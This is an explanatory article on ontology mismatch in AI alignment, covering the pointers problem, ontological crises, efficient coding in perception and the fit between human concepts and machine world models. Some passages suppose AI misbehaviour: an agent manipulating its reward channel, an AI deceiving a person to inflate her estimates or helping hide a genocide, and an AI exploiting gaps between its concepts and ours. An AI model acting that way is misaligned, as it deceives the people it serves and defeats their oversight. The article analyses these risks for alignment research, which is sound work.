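# Ontology mismatch between humans and AI: must a friendly AI represent human values in a human-like world model?

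## What does it mean for values to depend on a world model?

Ontology mismatch is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values. It arises when a person and a machine describe the same world in different terms, so that something the person cares about has no obvious counterpart in the machine's description. Suppose a woman on a train sees a stranger in tears and wants him to be happy. A complete physical description of the carriage would list every particle and its state, but it would have no entry for happiness or for strangers. If the man's happiness is in the description at all, it is a pattern across an enormous number of particles, and nothing in the list identifies that pattern.

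The woman has a world model, an internal model that she uses to explain what she senses and to predict the results of her actions. Her ontology is the vocabulary of that model, meaning the things, properties and relations she uses to describe the world. She does not think in terms of particles. Scientific theories have ontologies too, and when a theory changes, old words can lose their clear meaning. *What is ontology?*, an introductory essay on the discussion forum Less Wrong, gives the example of physicists moving from Newton to relativity, after which "gravitational force" and "simultaneity" no longer always make sense.

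She also never observes the man's happiness, but infers it from the light and sound that reach her. His happiness is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that an agent infers from observations and never observes directly. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) counts trees, rocks and cars as latent variables, and atoms as well, since no video of a tree determines the position of every atom in it. People can also care about differences between things that look alike. What looks like a smile may be a grimace, and the woman would mind the difference even if she could never detect it.

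Writers on the subject usually describe values precisely by borrowing the utility function from economics, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, writes it as U: O → ℝ, where O is the set of states in the agent's ontology and ℝ is the real numbers. The function is defined only on states in O, so it gives no value to a state described in another vocabulary. Real people may have no such function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's sense of value comes from many selectors that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and that no single utility function could replace them. But even conflicting preferences have to be about something, so they also depend on how the agent models the world.

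One more term. Lossy compression means encoding data in fewer bits by discarding some distinctions, after which nobody can fully recover the original. "Twenty-one degrees" is a lossy description of the air in a room: a vast number of arrangements of molecules fit it, and the reading does not tell them apart. "Happy" plausibly works the same way. Write x for the complete physical state of the carriage and c(x) for the description of it in the woman's model. If her values depend only on that description, then the value of the physical state is

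V(x) = U(c(x))

and any two physical states that c lumps together get the same value. She does not care which particles make up the happy man. The formula does assume that everything in her model answers to something physical, which can fail: Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

### How the question arose

"Friendly AI" is an older term for an advanced AI whose actions reliably serve human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early source, tried to describe the design such a mind would need. Around 2009 and 2010, contributors to Less Wrong argued about whether anyone could even state the goal of such a system, a difficulty they called the "ontology problem" or the "concepts problem". Part of the worry was that a concept gets its meaning from other concepts. A cat is a predator, a predator is an animal that hunts, and so on. Programmers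 could therefore hardly write "cat" into a machine one entry at a time, let alone "happiness", and whatever they did write might change its meaning as the machine learned. Others replied that a mind can form "cat" as a regularity in what it senses, with no hand-built dictionary. That would save programmers a lot of work, but the regularities the machine found might not be the ones people care about.

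De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had discussed these ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009. His 2011 paper formalized them and used the name "ontological crisis" for what an agent faces when it has replaced the world model its goal refers to. He imagined a machine with a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which the model represents as the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms. De Blanc also proposed a method, which he called ad hoc, for translating the old goal into the new model.

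The next step, in about 2012, was Kaj Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. Sotala was worried about a machine whose concepts never matched ours, rather than one that outgrows its own model, as de Blanc's does. He was answering the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had complained that warnings about minds picked at random were beside the point, since nobody was proposing to build a random mind. Sotala argued that even the kind of mind Goertzel had in mind, with a roughly human-like architecture, friendly-looking goals and a caring upbringing, had a very large chance of turning out unfriendly. He returned to the subject in 2015 with *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, one of four posts in the series *Concept Safety*, which treats concepts and ontologies as tools for achieving values.

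Wentworth's 2020 post gave this question its lasting name, the pointers problem, which he took from earlier posts by Abram Demski. The problem is to say what a person's latent variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another world model. New posts were still citing it in August 2026.

### Three claims and who makes them

The argument that a friendly AI needs something like the human world model combines three claims from different people, though people usually present them together as one.

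One view is that the human ontology is a lossy compression shaped by evolution. People have a concept for "happy" and none for most of the other patterns in the carriage because, on this view, tracking moods helped their ancestors and tracking the rest did not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes close to saying this. It holds that effective intelligence requires attention to what is relevant, and that relevance depends on a prior selection of the aspects of a situation that were associated with value in the past. It traces value itself to the needs of living things, which must take in low-entropy resources and expel high-entropy waste to stay alive. This thesis is about attention, though, and doesn't treat the whole human ontology as a compression in the technical sense defined by rate-distortion theory (the mathematics of the trade-off between how short an encoding is and how much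 accuracy it loses). The paper also expresses little concern about AI, arguing that an AI has no drive to maintain itself and so does not value its survival or growth at the expense of others.

Evolution can support a more pessimistic conclusion. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) pointed out that concepts such as kindness arose in humans through a process very different from the design of machine-learning systems, and saw no obvious reason to expect an AI to use them.

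Another claim, Wentworth's central thesis, is that human values are functions of that ontology. *Convergence of abstractions* states that human values "are in terms of the abstractions that humans use." The argument is by elimination. The inputs to human values cannot be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They cannot be sense data either, because the woman on the train wants the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. De Blanc rejects sense data for artificial agents on similar grounds. He discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. An agent with such a goal never faces an ontological crisis, because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes. But the reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the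 builders wanted, and the agent may manipulate it.

That leaves the world model, which lies between raw physics and raw sensation. This argument by elimination seems sound, but the singular in "the human ontology" is an idealisation, because humans have a family of overlapping ontologies. *Convergence of abstractions* observes that humans share many abstractions, such as "cat" and "pain", but disagree over whether a given colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a given case.

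Another claim is that a friendly AI must be able to express human concepts. Sotala argues for a stronger version, in which an AI will be friendly only if it has the goals we would want it to have, and will have those goals only if the concepts behind them are sufficiently similar to ours. Wentworth argues for a weaker version, in which an AI needs at least some notion of what a person's latent variables are, because otherwise it is meaningless to say that the AI has learned a function of them. He compares this to an AI "learning" to imitate grep, a program that searches text, without access to any text.

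Human values could depend on human concepts even if those concepts were not a product of evolution, and a machine that lacked the concepts would still have difficulty representing the values. The evolutionary claim gives a reason to doubt that a machine would share human concepts, since a machine with a different origin and different needs might compress the world differently.

### Having a concept, finding it and acting on it

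"The AI understands human values" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from failing to separate them. One meaning is that the AI's world model keeps the distinctions on which those values depend, a property called expressibility. Suppose a caterer's guest list for a wedding contains only names and table numbers. If two guests sit at the same table and one is allergic to nuts, the list fails at expressibility because it doesn't record the difference that matters for the menu.

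The firm gets a better list, with a column for nut allergies, but the employee who compiled it headed the columns with private abbreviations and has since left. The list meets the demand of expressibility because it records who has a nut allergy, but nobody knows which column holds that information. This is a failure of identification, the task of finding which part or function of a model corresponds to a given human concept. Eventually the cook works out that the column headed "K4" records nut allergies, but he still serves everyone the almond cake because the firm has already paid for it. Identification has now succeeded, but adoption has failed because the cook knows about the allergies and does not pursue the guests' safety.

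Let a(x) be the AI's description of the physical state x. The AI's model can express a human value V if there is some function g such that V(x) = g(a(x)) for every x. In other words, the AI never gives the same description to two states that the person values differently. A more detailed model is therefore safer on this count than a crude one, and a model that tracked every particle would keep every physical distinction anyone could care about. But g might be hopelessly long, and its length partly determines whether a machine of finite size can express V. In the 2024 post, Wentworth considers an extreme case in which a faithful translation of human concepts would not fit inside the system at all.

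Current systems meet this requirement more plausibly than the other two. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that developers first train today's models on a vast amount of human content, which plausibly gives them many human-like representations. It also notes that such models need to grasp early on what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean.

The pointers problem arises in identification. Less Wrong's reference entry on *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of an agent whose model contains a chair. Some function links the chair in the model to the chair in the world, and the problem is to work out that function. Usage of the term "identification" varies. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on whether advanced AI will think in human concepts, uses "ontology identification" to mean getting an agent to have a chosen ontology, and "ontology specification" to mean finding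 out which one it has.

Sotala argued that whether an AI comes to understand what we wanted is irrelevant unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way. A critic in the replies asked why a machine clever enough to work out what people mean by "Make people happy" would act on any other reading. Sotala answered that people can find out what evolution "wanted" hunger for, but they do not consult evolution's purposes before getting hungry. In the same way, an AI's programming is something the AI is, not an instruction it interprets. This answers the critic, since understanding alone does not change a goal, but it does not rule out builders making the right interpretation the machine's goal.

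Yudkowsky made the same distinction in his reply to Wentworth's 2024 post. Even if there is an adequate and not too large mapping from what the builders intend to the AI's ontology, he doubts that machine learning can robustly point the AI along it, and he guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Showing that some AI has a good concept of happiness would therefore not resolve his main worry.

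### Two senses of "must"

The question of whether a friendly AI must represent human values in a human-like world model can be read in two ways. It could mean whether the AI's entire model has to resemble a person's, or only whether it has to contain a model of human terms as one part, however strange the rest may be.

Human experts routinely use more than one ontology. A cardiologist reasons about valves and pressures and also knows what a patient means by "worn out". *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the general point that an agent can have more than one ontology, since humans do.

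The weaker demand is still substantive. In one thought experiment from these debates, an AI simulates the whole world as quantum fields. The simulation includes human brains, so in some sense it contains human concepts, but the AI doesn't use them in its own reasoning. Its builders would have no obvious part of the model to identify as "happiness". Human concepts are useful only if they form a part of the model that somebody, or the AI itself, can pick out and connect to the AI's goals.

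Sotala's draft falls between the two senses. As worded, it requires only the concepts behind the AI's goals to resemble ours. But he also suggests that an AI with a mostly correct ontology and a deviant concept of "time" might end up destroying humanity, and if "time" has to match, it is hard to see which concepts could safely differ. Wentworth clearly means the weaker sense, since he asks how an AI could learn a function of a person's latent variables without necessarily adopting that person's world model. He also gives a reason to resist the stronger sense, which is that an AI confined to the human model would inherit its errors and could be wrong about what its actions will do.

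The dependence of human values on human concepts supports only the weaker "must", which requires the AI's model to preserve certain distinctions but doesn't limit what else the model may contain. The stronger "must" needs the further premise that a machine cannot retain human concepts accurately unless it does all of its thinking in them.

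## How did compression and evolution shape the human world model?

The woman on the train notices that a stranger is unhappy and notices almost nothing else about the particles that make him up. Rate-distortion theory gives an exact meaning to the claim that evolution produced this selective picture by lossy compression. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, developed the theory to work out the fewest bits a sender needs when the receiver can tolerate some errors.

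### The fewest bits for a given error

Rate-distortion theory needs a description of the source, meaning which messages occur and how often, and a distortion measure, which scores how bad each possible difference between the original and the receiver's version is. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that any code can use while keeping the average distortion at or below D.

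The simplest case is a long series of fair coin tosses. Let each wrong toss in the receiver's version cost 1 and each right one cost 0, so that D is the error rate. For error rates up to one half,

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

H(D) is the number of bits per toss needed to list where the errors are, which explains the formula. If the sender follows the lossy message with a list of corrections, the receiver can recover the exact series, and no code can describe fair tosses in less than one bit each. The corrections account for at most H(D) of that bit, so the lossy message must carry at least 1 − H(D). Shannon proved that codes which handle long blocks of tosses together can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

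At an error rate of 11%, H(D) is almost exactly 0.5, so half a bit per toss is enough. If the sender instead transmits every other toss and the receiver guesses the rest, the message also takes half a bit per toss, but half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 25%.

All the tosses in this example matter equally, which is rarely true of what an animal sees. In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), the cognitive scientist Chris Sims gives the example of a bird that has to avoid a toxic species of butterfly. Suppose that half the butterflies are toxic, that half of each kind are male, and that the bird's visual system can pass on only one bit per butterfly. If only mistakes about toxicity harm the bird, the best code uses the whole bit for toxicity and leaves out sex. For a male butterfly looking for a mate, the best one-bit code for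 the same scene might do the opposite. Which code is better depends on the distortion measure, meaning how bad each kind of mistake is, and not on the scene itself.

Natural selection supplies the distortion measure, which is how much each confusion reduces an animal's survival and reproduction. A bird that confuses toxic butterflies with edible ones leaves fewer offspring on average, but confusing male butterflies with female ones makes no difference. The energy that eyes and brains consume limits the number of bits. In the notation V(x) = U(c(x)), selection acts on c, the function that turns physical states into descriptions. Selection favors efficient codes, but mutation, inherited anatomy or a changing environment could still leave an animal with a poor one, so whether human codes are efficient is an empirical question.

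### Are human perception and human words efficient codes?

Sims looked for an answer in a pattern that the psychologist Roger Shepard had described about thirty years earlier as a "universal law of generalization". The more two stimuli differ, the less often people confuse them, and the decline is exponential in their distance on a suitable psychological scale. Sims showed that any channel which minimises the cost of errors under a limit on capacity will produce this pattern. When costs are symmetrical and correct answers cost nothing, the result is

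G(x, y) = exp(s · L(x, y))

where G is the strength of generalization between stimuli x and y, L is the cost of mistaking one for the other, and s is a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity. The more the channel can carry, the more steeply confusion falls off.

Sims applied this to nine published data sets in which people had to identify tastes, colours, line lengths, consonants, musical timbres and other stimuli. The predictions differed from the observed values by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This close fit is less impressive than it looks, because he inferred the costs from the same confusions he set out to explain.

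His other tests are more informative. In a 1955 experiment, listeners identified consonants through six levels of noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information that gets through but doesn't change the penalty for each mistake, and he closely predicted how the slope would change, with no free parameters. In a 1978 experiment on loudness, people earned points exchangeable for money. When overestimates lost them more points than underestimates, the inferred penalties became lopsided in the same way, and when the payoffs were even, they stayed symmetrical. The loudness experiment bears most directly on the claim about evolution, because changing the penalties for mistakes changed the pattern of mistakes. However, the listeners may have adjusted their answers rather than what they heard, and confusion data alone can't separate the two.

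Sims also found the exponential pattern in JPEG, an image format that did not evolve. So if the pattern is a sign of efficient coding, it is a sign of efficient coding in general, not just the kind that evolution produces. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, instead derives the pattern from invariances that he argues must apply in any case, and contrasts this with explanations from information theory. The pattern itself seems robust. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2024) reports strong evidence for it from 390,819 judgments about natural images by 2,406 American participants. But because more than one theory predicts the pattern, the experiment with lopsided payoffs is better evidence for efficient coding.

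Words compress too. A speaker who calls a shirt "blue" gives the listener a region of colours and not an exact shade. To study this, Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby used a relative of rate-distortion theory called the information bottleneck. Instead of starting from a list of costs, the method names a second variable about which the code should stay informative. For colour words, the best vocabulary is the one that minimises

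I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

M is the colour the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the colour the listener has to work out. I(A; B) is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. The first term measures how complex the vocabulary is, and the second measures how much a listener learns from it. β sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. At a low β, the best vocabulary has one word for all colours, and it gains words as β rises. Because the best vocabulary depends on β, two languages could have very different colour vocabularies and both be efficient.

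*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) presents evidence that the bottleneck principle gives rise to human-like colour categories. It uses data from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with American English data for the same chips. For each language, the paper calculates how often speakers used each term for each chip.

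That evidence comes from many cultures, but it concerns how people compress percepts into words. Human colour vision is part of the input, so a vocabulary that is efficient for people may not be efficient for a creature with different eyes. Colour is also an easy case, with a few measurable dimensions. Neither Sims's nine data sets nor the colour survey includes anything like "friend" or "happy", so treating those concepts as efficient codes means extrapolating from much simpler ones.

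### Does fitness beat truth?

If natural selection determines which details compression keeps, the human ontology might reflect human needs and very little of the world. Donald Hoffman and his colleagues defend a view of this kind in *The interface theory of perception* (2015). They compare perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder on the screen may be stored far apart on the disk, and the folder is useful because it hides this.

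Hoffman's group starts from the fact that more of a good thing is often worse. An animal can die from too much water as well as too little. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez rebuilds the group's model with fruit that runs from green through yellow to black and is most nutritious in the middle. An animal sees three fruits, has four possible signals for colour, and takes the fruit with the highest-ranked signal. In this debate, a code for assigning signals to colours is "truthful" if a higher signal always means a colour further along the scale. The best truthful code earns an average payoff of 0.48. A code that gives unripe and rotten fruit the same signal earns 0.67, because it tracks nutrition directly. Hoffman's group let codes like these compete in simulated evolution, and the truthful ones died out. *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), Hoffman's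 summary of the work, concludes that truthful perceptions are "never more fit" than equally complex ones tuned to fitness.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, then turned the idea into a theorem. They assume a world of possible states, a smaller set of sensations, a fixed map from states to sensations, and a payoff for each state. Two strategies choose between sensations. "Truth" finds the most probable state behind each sensation and chooses the sensation whose state has the highest payoff. "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs of all the states behind each sensation, weighted by probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average. Their example has three foods and two sensations, A and B.

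| Food | How common | Payoff | Chance of causing A | Chance of causing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A most probably comes from the fair food and B from the poor food, so Truth chooses A, which has an average payoff of 5. Fitness-only chooses B, which has an average payoff of 6.6 because it comes from the rich food one time in five. More generally, the theorem shows that over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensations. This minimum is a third for four sensations and about 98% for a hundred.

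The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Both strategies receive the same sensations through the same map, so they differ in how they make decisions, not in how they perceive. Fitness-only also needs the probability of every state, which is at least as much knowledge of the world as Truth uses. Truth loses because it acts only on the most likely state. A person with accurate beliefs can follow Fitness-only, for example by taking an umbrella when she correctly believes there is a 40% chance of rain.

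The bound has two problems of its own. Prakash and colleagues get it by counting the ways the two strategies could favour the same sensation, which treats their preferences as unrelated even though both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. When sensations identify states reliably, the strategies will usually agree. The theorem also allows payoffs that jump wildly from one state to the next, whereas a little more water usually has about the same value as a little less.

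Hoffman's side can reply that the theorem was always conditional. The abstract of the published version starts from the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world, and Hoffman and his coauthors take the result as a reason to drop that assumption. But if the losing strategy fails because it ignores uncertainty, its failure doesn't count against inference about the world.

The simulations are harder to dismiss, since the codes themselves differ in them. Martínez accepts their definition of truth and changes one feature of the model. Some bark beetles choose a host tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In his version, the best tree has a weak smell if its bark is dark and a strong smell if its bark is light. The part of the beetle that processes smell doesn't receive the bark colour, which comes in through the eyes. A smell code that tracks payoff for one bark colour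 does badly for the other, and its average payoff is 0.40. A code that compromises between the two averages 0.44. A truthful code, which simply preserves the order of smells and leaves the decision to a later stage that also receives the bark colour, averages 0.66. The truthful code does best whenever the best smells for dark and light bark are more than about one standard deviation of the payoff curve apart.

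Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, extended the point from two settings to thousands of tasks. Their simulated creatures sorted eleven quantities of a resource into two percepts, red and green, and kept the same sorting whatever the task. After 1,500 generations, a truthful code dominated in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The result depends on the assumption that perception does not change with a person's goals, which psychologists dispute. If a stick looked entirely different to someone who wanted firewood than to someone who wanted a weapon, a separate interface could serve each goal.

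A code can also count as truthful in these models while conveying very little. The winning creatures could only tell "less" from "more", so their code was truthful but extremely lossy. Compression can discard some distinctions and still represent the rest correctly.

### How needs select variables

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the world as one species perceives it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops and uses warmth and touch to find a place to feed. A deer and a dog are the same thing in the tick's umwelt, and the colour of the sky is absent from it. The tick's needs determine which features of the forest it perceives, but those features are real.

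Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a recent preprint, offers mathematics that captures part of this idea. Let f(w) be the value that matters for some task when the world is in state w. The task distance between two states is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

where E is an average over all the tasks that a creature faces, weighted by how common and how important they are. If the distance is zero, no task depends on the difference, and the creature can merge the two states for free. Any other merger costs something. Dalla Riva proves that a fixed code serves every task perfectly if and only if it merges no pair with a positive distance. For the tick, deer and dog are at distance zero or close to it. New tasks can add to the distinctions that a perfect code must keep and can never remove one.

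A creature with too few percepts has to merge some pairs of states that matter, and the best code merges the pairs whose confusion does the least harm. Dalla Riva suggests that this is why raptors, whose lives are dominated by hunting, see movement sharply but the texture of still objects poorly. In his simulations of eleven states, even creatures with enough percepts lost distinctions of small value. When every pair of states differed clearly for some task, about 65% of the population ended up with a code that kept all the states distinct. When some pairs hardly differed for any task, almost none of the population had such a code, because selection against merging those pairs was too weak to overcome mutation.

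The same framework shows what is wrong with perceiving only how good things are, a point Dalla Riva credits to a 2015 commentary by Anderson. An animal that perceives its salt level only as "bad" doesn't know whether to drink or to look for salt. To correct the problem, it has to know whether it has too much salt or too little, which is a fact about salt and not only about fitness.

### What learning, language and culture add

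Evolution fixed some parts of how humans compress information about the world. The eye has three types of cone cell for colour, so it reduces any mixture of wavelengths to three numbers. Two lights with quite different spectra look identical if those numbers match, and education can't help a person see the difference unaided. Screens rely on this when they mix red and green light to imitate yellow.

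Every group in the World Color Survey had human eyes, but their languages divide the colour chips differently, and children learn whichever division the adults around them use. If colour vocabularies are efficient, something other than genetic selection must have made them so. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, used neural networks to test whether cultural evolution could have done this. In iterated learning, each generation learns its words from the output of the generation before. When the networks also had to use the words to communicate, they arrived at colour vocabularies that were efficient by the bottleneck measure and similar to human ones. Neither iterated learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly. The experiment shows that cultural evolution can produce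 efficient colour vocabularies, but leaves open whether it produced the human ones.

Individual learning lets people form concepts that evolution did not select for. Berke and colleagues note that a person might see a tree branch as a splint, a flagpole or a replacement leg for a standing desk. Our ancestors were not selected for skill with standing desks, but people can still form the concept of a branch as a desk leg because their perception preserves general facts about the branch, such as its length and stiffness, that they can use for a new goal.

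These additions change the distortion measure as well as the code. An ill-chosen colour word causes a misunderstanding, and a poor idea of what makes a good desk leg leads to a broken desk, but neither error need affect how many children a person has. The concepts of friendship and happiness presumably depend partly on inherited social emotions and partly on what people have found worth telling each other, and we can't tell from the studies of perception how much each contributed. Those studies also don't explain how a genome could attach motives to concepts that each person has to learn, which is a separate puzzle about human values.

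### How much comes from human needs?

The evidence supports a qualified version of the claim that evolution shaped the human ontology by lossy compression. The senses certainly discard most of what reaches them, and what they keep fits the needs of an animal like us. But evolution is only one source of the pressures that shape the compressed representation, and that representation is not arbitrary where it serves many purposes at once.

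Human concepts therefore probably differ in how specific they are to humans. "Red" is highly specific, because it groups together spectra that have little in common except their effect on human cones. An observer with other receptors would have no reason of its own to draw that boundary. "Longer" and "heavier" are much less specific, because they matter for so many tasks that almost any creature that handles objects would benefit from tracking which ones are longer or heavier. "Tree" is probably closer to "longer" than to "red", since loggers, birds and forest fires all respond to the same bundle of properties. Wentworth's work on natural latents is an attempt to say in general which variables are less specific to humans.

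Happiness is harder to classify. It is a real regularity in what people do, and anyone who has to predict or cooperate with people can use it. But for an observer whose tasks never depended on people's moods, a happy man and an unhappy one would be at task distance zero, and an efficient code would merge them. How much of the human ontology a machine would share therefore depends heavily on its tasks. Even a machine with a great deal of capacity could lack a human distinction if none of its tasks required it.

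## Why might an AI with a different world model fail to express human values?

If an AI's world model does not distinguish a happy man from an unhappy one, no goal stated in terms of that model can favour one over the other. Even a model that predicts the world better than any person's might have no concepts that obviously correspond to the things people value.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth opens *The Pointers Problem* with an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little attention. He ranks most of them as high as the peaceful worlds because their pictures don't show the genocide, and he gives a low rank only to the few whose pictures include news footage of mass graves. His rankings fit the rule "keep genocide out of the news" better than the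 rule "prevent genocide", and an AI that learned the first rule would help hide the killings.

To find out what went wrong, Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal reasoner. Her world model consists of variables X linked by cause and effect, and she chooses the actions that maximise her expected utility, E[u(X)]. She cares about u(X), the utility of how things really are, but most of the variables are latent, so she can only calculate her estimate, E[u(X)]. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she can hope that he is living happily even if she never finds out whether he is. Her utility can also depend on people she has never thought about, because Wentworth lets her fill in the details of her model only when they are needed for a decision.

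A person's rankings of pictures reveal only her estimates of u(X), the value she places on the variables X in her world model. An AI can raise those estimates by deceiving her, when it ought to raise u(X) itself. But u takes her variables as inputs, and the AI's model has variables of its own. Some of hers may match nothing in the AI's model or in the world. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth therefore calls it a type error to speak of values being satisfied outside the model that defines them. In programming, a type error means giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a name.

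She could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. This would work if she could trace every consequence of each action, if her model predicted those consequences accurately, and if her model could represent the actions. Real people fall short of all three conditions. For example, a premodern thinker asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering would have had no concept of a gene. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either, since a person's choices can't show how much she cares about strangers her choices don't affect.

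Wentworth concludes that an AI will inherit human errors if it uses the human model, but may have no inputs for the human utility function if it uses its own. Improving the AI's model doesn't help, because no single model can match both the world and the human model where the human model is wrong.

The dilemma is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because an AI can keep human terms alongside a more accurate model, as a cardiologist does who also knows what a patient means by "worn out". The AI then needs a way to translate between the two, and Wentworth grants that some human concepts refer to something an outsider could find. Trees form a repeating pattern, so examining one tells an observer something about the next, and an alien with a radically different model could notice this. The difficulty is greatest for concepts, probably including "dignity", that may be neither clear regularities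 like trees nor clear mistakes like ghosts.

A commenter who had worked on the same problem objected to having outsiders design the translation between a person's concepts and the AI's, because the person has her own preferences about how to translate them. She also has preferences about whose beliefs to use. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, its plans will look bad to her even if it has her utility function exactly right. The commenter proposed that the AI learn which beliefs, and which ways of revising concepts, people would endorse on reflection. People have some practice at revising their concepts, since they often find out that something they valued was never real. But what a person would endorse on reflection is a latent variable, so the AI would still have to represent at least one difficult human concept correctly.

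### Sotala's premises

Sotala reaches a more alarming conclusion from stronger premises. In the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, he assumes that people will eventually lose control over what an advanced AI does. To keep it acting as they want after that, its builders must define both their intentions and the concepts that make up those intentions. Sotala claims that the AI may exploit any difference between its concepts and ours, probably with catastrophic results.

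His remaining premises explain why some difference would remain despite the builders' best efforts. Everyday concepts are complicated and have no fully satisfactory definitions. A machine without human inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that shape how people generalise from examples, would probably mislearn those concepts even when it seemed to have learned them. Nobody could check for these errors, because the machine's concepts would be too opaque to read.

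The argument depends mainly on the premise about exploitation. An AI that searches for the easiest way to reach its goal will tend to find cases where its concept and ours diverge, if those cases are easy to bring about. But "any difference" is too strong. No two people have exactly the same concept of happiness, and if Sotala is right that satisfactory definitions don't exist, there is often no exact human concept for a machine to match. A more defensible premise is that a difference is dangerous when the AI can bring about situations where the two concepts diverge, and people care a lot about the divergence.

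One critic of the draft asked how similar an ontology has to be to count as similar enough, which Sotala had not specified. He also pointed to programs that serve people without sharing their concepts. Google Maps, for example, correctly handles a request to go to McDonald's. Another commenter replied that a human travel agent would do much better. A more direct answer is that a route planner only chooses between routes that all end at the restaurant, so it has no opportunity to exploit a faulty concept of "restaurant" or "hungry". The example shows that a narrow range of actions can make a conceptual mismatch harmless, but not that the mismatch would stay harmless in a system with a wide range.

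### A room with eight states

An AI can fail to express human values in two ways, and a small example shows the difference. Suppose a hospital room is warm or cool, its light is on or off, and the patient is in pain or comfortable. These three features give eight possible states, all equally likely. A nurse cares only about whether the patient is in pain.

One machine has a one-bit model that keeps only the temperature. All it can do, as far as its model goes, is change the probability p that the room is warm. Half of the warm states include pain, and so do half of the cool ones, so for every option

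expected pain = p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

No goal stated in this model can make the machine prefer relief to suffering. In the earlier notation, a(x) is the same for a state with pain and a state without it, but V(x) differs, so no function g can satisfy V(x) = g(a(x)). The nurse's instructions cannot fix this failure of expressibility unless the machine gets a better model. If cold rooms made pain more likely, the machine could reduce pain a little by heating the room, but it still could not represent the relief a painkiller gives.

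A second machine has a three-bit model and distinguishes all eight states. A yes/no concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts, and exactly one is "the patient is in pain". The machine can therefore express the nurse's value, but it has to identify which of the 256 she means. Each state she labels halves the number of candidates. After five labels, 2³ = 8 candidates remain that fit all her labels and differ only on the other three states, so the machine still can't identify hers. Here she could label all eight states, but a room with thirty yes/no features has more than a billion states.

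People usually need fewer examples because they expect concepts to be simple. If the machine assumed the nurse's concept was one of its own three variables, two well-chosen labels would be enough. But whether this works depends on the machine's variables. Suppose they are temperature, light, and "mismatch", which is "yes" when either the light is on or the patient is in pain, but not both.

| Light | Patient | Mismatch |
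|---|---|---|
| Off | In pain | Yes |
| Off | Comfortable | No |
| On | In pain | No |
| On | Comfortable | Yes |

This model has lost no information, since the pain can be worked out from the light and the mismatch. Suppose the nurse works nights and labels only the four dark states. In the dark, mismatch and pain always occur together, so the simplest hypothesis in the machine's vocabulary is that she is labeling mismatch. With the light on, that hypothesis is wrong every time. A machine that tried to prevent mismatch would relieve pain in the dark and cause it when the light is on. A single label from a lit room would expose the error, but the nurse has no reason to think that the light matters.

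### Do human values have a shape?

Philosophers had a related argument well before anyone applied it to machines. It often concerns thick concepts, such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts with thin ones such as "right" and "bad". In 1981 John McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in value without differing in some other way. But he pointed out that the acts a value term applies to might still have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Someone given only non-evaluative descriptions could then study a long list of cruel acts and have no idea which other acts to add. Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness".

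If acts that differ in cruelty always differ physically too, an AI with a complete physical model can express cruelty. But if cruelty is also "shapeless", meaning that cruel acts share no physical pattern, the AI will have difficulty identifying them, because in physical terms they form an endless list of cases with no rule behind it.

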